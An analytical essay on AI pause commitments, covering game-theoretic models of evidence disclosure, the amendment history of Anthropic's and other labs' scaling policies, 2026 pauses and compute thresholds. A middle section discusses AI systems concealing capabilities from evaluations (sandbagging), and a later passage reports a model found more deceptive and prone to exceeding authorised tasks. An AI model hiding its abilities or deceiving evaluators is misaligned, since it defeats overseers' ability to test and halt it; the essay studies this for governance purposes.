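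Orlov and colleagues apply this to drug recalls in the United States, where the firm usually wants to wait for stronger evidence of side effects than the regulator does. At first, the firm runs noisy tests that are unlikely to uncover harm. If enough bad news accumulates, it runs a highly informative test and voluntarily recalls the drug if the test confirms the problem. Firms can make their promise of later tests more credible by outsourcing trials to research organisations. The model predicts that such trials are more informative on average but significantly delayed.

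An agent who wants the principal to act early ends up disclosing all the evidence right away. When the principal is close to acting, the agent is tempted to release some evidence to hurry the decision. The principal expects this and waits for the evidence, so the agent releases it even earlier.

The earlier finding that a body can trust a developer's advice to stop more than its advice to release concerned advice without proof. That finding reverses if the developer can neither fake nor hide test results, because a developer that needs permission has to show them, while one that is trying to put off a halt can ration them. A rule that stops development unless the body approves it should therefore bring out more evidence than one that lets development continue until the body objects. This depends on the body being able to wait and on no result staying hidden.

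Advisers can also use later disclosures to prolong a pause. *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a worker on a task whose difficulty only someone else knows. An initial disclosure makes the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, the worker learns this only after doing enough work that finishing is worthwhile.

Suppose a body can pause AI development for safety work. It loses 1 unit of value for each month of the pause and gains 10 if the work is finished. Easy work takes 6 months and hard work takes 14, so the body would not start a project it knew was hard. Out of 100 projects, 40 are easy and 60 are hard. An adviser who wants long pauses identifies 20 of the hard projects at the start. Half of the other 80 are hard, so the body sees an even chance of a net gain or a net loss of 4 on each, and is just willing to begin. After six months, the adviser reveals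 which of these are hard. Finishing a hard project takes eight more months and gains 10, so the body continues. It ends up losing 14 to gain 10, although each decision was reasonable when the body made it. A fixed end date would prevent this, but would also end some pauses when finishing the work had become worthwhile.

### A schedule the adviser will keep to

An adviser can sometimes make its promise of later evidence credible by releasing part of the evidence early. Suppose the body can decide at any time whether to go ahead, and each month of waiting reduces its payoff by 2. At a 20 percent chance of danger, going ahead has an expected payoff of 2. If the body had a conclusive answer before deciding, its expected payoff would be 8. The answer is therefore worth 6, which is what the body would lose by waiting three months.

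An adviser who wants the longest pause it can be sure of could promise a conclusive answer in month 3 and say nothing until then. By month 3, the body has already borne the losses from waiting, and the chance of danger is still 20 percent. The adviser would then prefer to ask for another three months on the same terms, and a body that foresees this won't wait at all.

*Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) proves that an adviser in this position always has a best plan it will still want to follow at every later date. The revised plan keeps the receiver waiting just as long but discloses the information gradually instead of in a single announcement. The paper's method gives this schedule for the example.

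| Month | Chance of danger after good news | Chance of danger after bad news | Value of a conclusive answer | Cost of waiting for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% (no news yet) | 20% (no news yet) | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 13% | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

By month 2 the body is nearly sure, and a conclusive answer would add only 2 to its payoff. If the adviser tried to delay that answer from month 3 to month 4, waiting for it would lower the body's payoff by 4, so the body would decide immediately. The adviser therefore gains nothing by stalling. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that this works because the adviser can't take back information after releasing it, whereas someone who promises money can give it and later take it away.

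The plan is time-consistent for the adviser, but the body gains nothing from it, because it loses 6 by waiting for an answer worth 6. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adviser who only wants to prolong the wait always leaves the receiver with no net gain. An evaluator with better intentions could still use the method. A laboratory that publishes results every month has less left to withhold at the end than one that promises a single final report, so its schedule is easier to believe.

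Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, show when an adviser needs these interim results. If each extra month of waiting benefits the adviser more than the last and harms the receiver no more, a plain instruction to continue is generally enough. If each month benefits the adviser less and harms the receiver more, the best plan starts with a period when the receiver clearly gains by waiting. The adviser will later be tempted to exploit that gain, and informative interim results remove the temptation by using up the gain. An AI pause probably fits the second case, because the harm from waiting tends to grow as teams scatter and rivals catch up.

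What evidence an adviser looks for also depends on its motives. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a prosecutor wants a conviction and gains publicity from a long trial. The prosecutor's best strategy is to search for conclusive proof of innocence and obtain a conviction if none turns up by the end. A cautious evaluator who benefits from a long review could similarly search for proof of safety, then recommend a halt if none has turned up when time runs out. So the body should check what an evaluation could find as well as when its results are due.

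A missed publication date can be evidence too. One paper models a central bank whose best plan is to reveal moderate conditions first and extreme ones later, so a long silence increasingly suggests that conditions are extreme. The paper compares this with March 2020, when the Federal Reserve withheld its usual economic projections at the onset of COVID-19. If an AI evaluator publishes on fixed dates, a body that relies on its reports can draw a similar conclusion from a late one, although the delay may only mean that the evaluator is short of staff.

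### Repeated false alarms

A body that promises to halt on a warning will often halt a safe technology. With the test in the example, half of all warnings are false, so three warnings in a row will all be false 12.5 percent of the time. With the cautious adviser, three quarters are false, and the figure rises to 42 percent. Such a run is not a reason to ignore the next warning in either case, because the body already accounted for the rate of false alarms when it made its promise. A body that expects to lose patience should set a higher threshold when it makes the promise.

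The body may never learn which warnings were false, since nobody finds out what a halted technology would have done, but it can count the warnings it receives. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that a receiver who tracks how often an adviser sends each message can partly hold the adviser to a rule. In the example, an honest evaluator should report a warning for 32 percent of technologies. Such an evaluator would report warnings for at least eight of the first ten only about once in 400 times.

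Counting warnings cannot show whether the evaluator flagged the right technologies, because an evaluator that flagged 32 percent of them at random would pass. A limit on the number of warnings works better if the evaluator, however cautious, would rather stop a dangerous technology than a safe one, because it will then save its warnings for the dangerous ones.

### When the AI shapes the evidence

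The AI under test can also affect the evidence. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) models an AI as an adviser who knows more than the user and has different aims, and analyzes how much the user can still benefit. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory and information design more widely to assess AI evaluations.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this kind of reasoning to a rule that halts any highly capable AI. The model treats AI systems as if they had preferences, on the basis of how they behave, and makes no claim about their inner states. Let V be the value of continuing to the AI and η the chance that an evaluation detects concealment. If hiding its capability costs the AI less than

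(1 − η) × V,

it gains by hiding. If continuing is worth 10 and hiding costs 2, evaluators would have to detect more than 80 percent of attempts to remove the incentive.

The argument applies to well-aligned systems too, as long as they value continuing. Mohseni proves that under these conditions every highly capable AI hides its capability, whatever its alignment, if such systems are rare enough that people won't halt without evidence. The AI is then like the eager adviser at the start of the example, who reveals nothing because the body is already going ahead. Evaluators who catch an AI hiding its capability learn that it is capable, but not that it is misaligned.

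Concealment can make a test worse than having no test. Suppose every dangerous technology in the example is an AI system that hides the danger from the test. The test still wrongly flags 16 of the 80 safe systems but passes all 20 dangerous ones, so every warning is false. An all-clear leaves the chance of danger at about 24 percent, just below the cutoff, so a body that understood this would still go ahead. A body that trusts the test and waits for it gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, compared with 4.68 if no system hides and 3.8 if it scales up at once. Even if dangerous systems hide only a little over 20 percent of the time, waiting for the test is worse than scaling up at once.

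How serious this is depends on whether AI systems behave as if continuing were worth a great deal to them. If developers trained a system to accept being halted, V would be small and the system would have little reason to hide. But the body can't assume that the training worked, because that is part of what it needs to test. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. These experiments show that models can do this, which is weaker evidence than models doing it unprompted.

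Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone, since that gives every capable AI a reason to appear weaker. A rule that also takes safeguards into account would give a capable system with good safeguards less to lose by showing what it can do. A badly safeguarded system would still gain by hiding its abilities, and an AI can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. The body deciding whether to halt should therefore trust a low score less than a high one, and look for evidence that the system can't alter, such as records of the computation used to train it.

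## Company promises to pause on a condition

An AI company that promises to pause usually runs the tests itself, decides what the results mean and can rewrite the promise. Most of these promises are conditional pause commitments, which means the company pauses if a model reaches a stated capability before the matching safeguard is ready. The capability might be helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and the safeguard might be security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model.

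People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on what would show that it is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky defended conditional pauses on this ground in *We're Not Ready* (2023). At the time, he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and was married to Anthropic's president. He would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause, but expected a conditional one to win much wider support. He also thought that people who had accepted the need to prepare for a pause could revise the conditions later, as companies have often done since.

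### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay new releases, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the required safeguards.

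Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic would run tests every three months and every time a model's effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the test thresholds so that a model would cross them at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become a real concern. If a model crossed a threshold just after one test, Anthropic would therefore test it again before it reached that level.

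If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test was too cautious, the company would write a better one and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the necessary security in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to it, and senior executives would decide whether to delete it.

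Anthropic had to stop before it could rewrite the rule. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have reduced the pressure from investments that a pause would leave idle. It wrote that the existence of dangerous models at other companies "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

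Commenters on Karnofsky's essay disagreed about how clear the conditions were. One called them very clear and quoted them. Another replied that only one of the quoted passages gave a specific condition, and that none gave the length of a pause or the terms for ending it. The policy did say that the safeguards for the next level would end a pause. But Anthropic had left level 4 and above undefined, so nobody could tell how long a pause at those levels might last.

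Anthropic could also change the policy, under rules that prevented secret changes but little else. The board had to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes. The company also had to publish the amendment before acting on it.

### Amending a promise instead of breaking it

In the earlier example with the less careful rival, going ahead after a warning is worth −10 to the body and stopping is worth −15, so it prefers to go ahead by a margin of 5. A public promise will lead the body to stop only if breaking it would lower the value of going ahead by more than 5, perhaps through lost trust among employees, customers and regulators.

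Suppose the company would lose 8 by breaking its promise. That looks like enough to make it keep the promise, but if it would lose only 3 by amending the promise, it will amend it and go ahead. The strength of an amendable promise therefore depends on the smaller of the two losses. The company probably loses least by amending when the threshold still looks far away, because few outsiders will be watching and the company can truthfully say that no model has crossed the threshold.

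The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records repeated amendments. In October 2024, version 2 replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It lengthened the interval for fine-tuning and similar improvements from three months to six, and dropped the sixfold margin because Anthropic judged the science of testing too immature to measure it. Self-replication became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. But version 2 also extended the policy by adding a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research.

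Version 2 also broadened the emergency exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This exception is in a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which is version 2.2. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

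Under version 2.2, a pause was close to a last resort. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. These measures might include blocking some of the model's answers or storing the model on an isolated network. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw or delete the model. The company would also pause the training of any equally capable model until it met the level 3 security standard, but training could continue while safeguards against misuse by customers were unfinished. The same two officers decided whether the safeguards were adequate and also proposed changes to the policy.

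The condition arose once under this version. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold, and later described the cost as reasonable. The if-then form worked well here, but because the safeguards were ready, the promise required no pause. The episode therefore gives little evidence about what Anthropic would have done without them.

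### What version 3 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. On this point Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

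Competition from rivals was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its risks every three to six months, and grade itself on a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. Stronger measures, such as protection against theft by capable states, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

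In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a "highly capable" model, or is close to having one, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

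Both promises are easy to keep, because a company loses little by stopping after a warning if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are all being careful. If a reckless rival is close behind, stopping may become the worse choice, and Anthropic makes no promise for that case. This is an example of what Strotz called consistent planning, which means promising only what one will later want to do. The new promise is more likely to hold than the old one, but it gives other people much less protection in the case that worries them most.

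The definition of "highly capable" also limits the promise. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two ordinary years' progress in one, so if more computation and better methods normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, they would have to give an 81-fold one.

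Anthropic narrowed this definition in July. The threshold is no longer met if AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace as other sources of progress run out, even if progress would be far slower without the tools. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. That is defensible, but the definition now excludes a case in which AI does much of the work of building its successors.

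The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would cause the same risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Since April, the policy has said explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and it now says the company "would strongly consider" doing so.

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but later changed their minds. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They also thought the old policy created a perverse incentive, because if declaring a threshold crossed would badly hurt a company, the company has a reason not to declare it. Anthropic could have left the promise in place and used its exception, but then it would have had a reason to play down its own contribution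 to the risk. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company wouldn't follow.

Williams and Freund still saw real losses. A pause would have shown everyone that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk and defends going ahead will attract far less attention. Anthropic had also let people believe that its old promise was firmer than it was. And if the company thinks only collective action will work, they argue, it should push harder for regulation. That last point seems right, since a company's admission that it cannot safely stop alone is a reason to give someone else the power to stop all of them.

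### Rivals in other companies' promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of internal safety advisers makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

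OpenAI also has a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote of the same year, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

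In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in 2024, Google DeepMind planned to pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the 2025 revision, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

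In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Anthropic's current policy promises to hold back when the company is clearly ahead, while OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing when it is behind. In principle the two fit together, since a leader that no longer fears being overtaken can be more careful. But the charter's condition is very hard to apply. OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor shared its values and cared enough about safety, when its own investors stood to lose most from that judgement. A company that wanted to keep competing could always find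 some fault with the competitor.

### What companies did in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after internal tests, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded safety testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face the month before.

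Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the work.

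On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this as being able, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company could have tried to argue for a lower category, but it applied the label for the first time and accepted the stronger safeguards that came with it. This is the clearest case so far of a company acting on a condition it had written down in advance, although it slowed work on the model rather than stopping it.

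OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1.

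On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the usual default, since a run would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those common in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for now.

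Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

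How much a pause reduces risk depends on whether it covers training, internal use or release. A halt to release protects the public from misuse, but the model could still escape control inside the company or help build its successor. Anthropic's delay to training is therefore more significant than a delay to release would have been.

Amodei described the decision as proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The policy did not require the pause, and Anthropic has not published any test that must be passed in January. The pause therefore shows that the company is willing to accept a six-week delay, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would honor a promise that had become much harder to keep.

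Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This counts against the fear that shareholders will punish any pause. But it was only the opening price, and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend. Investors may also have read a short delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be, and they might react very differently to a delay of a year.

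An AI-assisted summary of a post by OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that it said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Stopping only if others stop

Amodei argues against stopping now in the same essay in which he promised to stop if safe development came to seem impossible. He considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He wants the industry to slow down enough to guide AI development safely.

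New evidence would affect these reasons differently. A treaty with China could remove the worry about authoritarian states. Evidence that alignment was failing would undermine the belief in safe development, and Amodei says Anthropic would then stop even if its rivals did not. Anthropic's policy does not include that commitment. It makes delay conditional on Anthropic having a clear lead or on its rivals being careful, so the one-line promise in Amodei's essay is broader than anything the company's board has approved.

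In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei's whole case depends on the premise that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, which Amodei asserts but doesn't argue for. Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors. He thinks that a company racing to stay in front makes others race too, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

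Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. OpenAI has promised to advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In the post by Altman and Brockman, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

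A promise to stop if everyone else stops requires nothing of a company while others carry on, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if its rivals agreed to stop. It is still useful, because if several companies have said publicly that rivals are their only reason for continuing, each will find it harder to give a new reason once the rivals have stopped. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also pointed to rivals. Employees can also give a company a reason to keep its promise, because if its researchers leave over a broken one, it loses the people it needs to compete.

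### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The most systematic evidence concerns commitments that demand much less of companies than a pause would. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

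The study used only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have kept quiet about its security, possibly for good reasons. But outsiders can't rely on a promise if nobody can check whether it was kept, and scores varied widely between companies. If some companies do not visibly keep easy promises, there is little reason to expect them to keep one that might make them lose their position in the industry.

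In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists four ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without first updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk.

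The lapses look small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but its response to them is more revealing. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about placeholder tasks, and dropped the fixed margin. The missing techniques were the only lapse that led mainly to better practice. Each revision had a sensible reason, but a company that relaxes the requirements it misses will have a good compliance record whatever it does.

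Anthropic's 2025 policy and its current one both provide for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures. The review should catch late tests and missing reports, but it would not catch a weakened threshold, because reviewers check the company against the policy in force at the time.

### Learning or abandonment

Supporters of these amendments argue that Anthropic is revising its policy as it learns, since nobody in 2023 knew how to test for dangerous capabilities and the company warned from the start that it would make revisions. Critics say it abandons each promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Readers can rarely tell from an amendment's text which side is right, because a company can nearly always present a change as the result of learning.

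The timing of a change can help show whether a company revised its condition because of new information or to avoid pausing. A change made before the condition starts to constrain the company, while the threshold is still far away, gives it no immediate advantage, so the change is more likely to reflect what the company has learnt.

| Change to Anthropic's policy | Where the condition stood |
|---|---|
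| October 2024: self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards | All models still at level 2 |
| March 2025: no more promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one | Two months before level 3 safeguards took effect |
| May 2025: level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The month in which those safeguards took effect |
| February 2026: no more threshold for automating a junior researcher's work | Two weeks after Anthropic called it increasingly hard to rule out |
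| February 2026: security against capable states becomes a recommendation | Before any model had reached the levels that required it, by Anthropic's account |

The first and last changes pass the test fairly well. The change to the research threshold does worst. Under the old policy, crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. On 24 February, Anthropic dropped the threshold, and the next one was much higher. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and has continued to promise risk reports, so it kept part of the old commitment, but it gave up the obligation to conclude that the risks were acceptable.

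The timing test has a weakness, though, because a company studies a rule most closely when it is about to apply it. A company that is learning honestly will therefore also amend its rules just before a condition takes effect. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders may be an example. It argued that the dangers at level 3 came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a few employees capable of stealing it added little risk. An engineer might well notice this only while building the safeguards.

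If a company changes its rules only because it has learned more, it should sometimes find that a rule about to bind is too weak. Anthropic has tightened its policy several times, for example by adding thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and by letting the Trust request outside reviews in 2026. But those changes concerned procedure or distant capabilities, while most of the changes to rules closest to binding loosened what the company had to do. That pattern is closer to what the critics would predict, although a handful of amendments can't prove them right.

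OpenAI's case shows that a company can amend a commitment late without trying to evade it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold, which fails the test on timing alone. But it held back its largest training run in the meantime, added expensive monitoring and then applied the Critical label. A company that stays paused while it rewrites a rule gains no time by rewriting it. Anthropic's original policy required companies to pause before rewriting, which may be its most useful provision.

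We can apply the earlier test to the exception for rivals by asking whether Anthropic would have accepted it when it first made the promise. In 2023, the company considered that dangerous models might exist elsewhere and refused to treat them as an excuse, so it can't claim that rivals were always an implied exception. In October 2024, when no threshold was close, it added a broad exception in a footnote, and version 3 later made that exception prominent. If Anthropic abandoned its original promise, it did so mostly through the footnote, well before the change that people noticed.

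A company could remove much of this doubt by applying any loosening of its policy only to models whose training has not yet begun. It could still use what it learns to change the rules for later models, but it could not escape a condition by rewriting it at the last moment. If Anthropic had done this in February 2026, the old research threshold would still have applied to Opus 4.6.

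## Compute thresholds as automatic triggers

A company that judges its own models can usually argue that the latest one falls just short of a capability threshold. The amount of computation used in training is harder to dispute. But it doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and as training methods improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

### Why a count is hard to argue with

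Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text (a word or part of one). A model with 400 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

The run's compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An H100, one of Nvidia's main AI chips, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 20,000 of them would finish this run in about 87 days. A developer can do these calculations before the run starts, and an outsider who knows how many chips the developer has and how long they ran can check them afterwards.

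Suppose the evidence in the numerical example puts the chance of danger at 26 percent, just above the body's cutoff of 25 percent. If the body is under pressure to continue, it can settle on 24 percent, and nobody could prove that estimate dishonest. But a body that has promised to halt any run above 10^26 operations can continue a run of 1.5 × 10^26 only by falsifying the record or changing the rule, and other people can see a rule change.

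A compute threshold also moves the decision earlier, because a developer knows the size of a run when it plans it, before there is a finished model with customers waiting. If firms believe the limit will hold, they have no reason to build data centres for runs that exceed it.

To get this certainty, the body has to ignore evidence. In the example, a limit that halts a run whatever the tests show is worth 0, while waiting for the test and obeying it is worth 4.68. An outright halt does better only when the chance of danger is above the cutoff found earlier, which is 57 percent for a body that would obey the test and 25 percent for one that would ignore it.

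### What today's thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

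California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new one. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards for these documents, according to the California Assembly's analysis. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

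New York's RAISE Act also uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

None of these laws stops a training run that exceeds the compute threshold. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely, among other requirements that SB 53 left out, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The fines are also small compared with the cost of training. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, while a run of 10^26 operations costs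 about $140 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

### A limit that stops development

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would use compute limits to stop development. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but the ban would rule out new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24.

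The draft also covers chips, because people could otherwise evade the limits by training models in secret. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. The coalition would find existing chips through supply records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips at first, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of the inspectors' work.

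The draft allows governments to modify the limits during the negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and monitoring. The drafters require few parties to consent to a change so that the agreement can respond quickly. This helps if new evidence supports a lower limit, but the council can raise the limit just as quickly if both powers come to want the benefits of a larger model.

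### How better algorithms wear a limit out

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, about the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, a capability that needs C operations today will need C / 6^t operations after t years.

| Years from now | Operations needed for a capability that takes 10^26 today | Operations needed today to match a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
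| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

A body that lowers its compute limit tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress, assuming a sixfold gain each year (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years).

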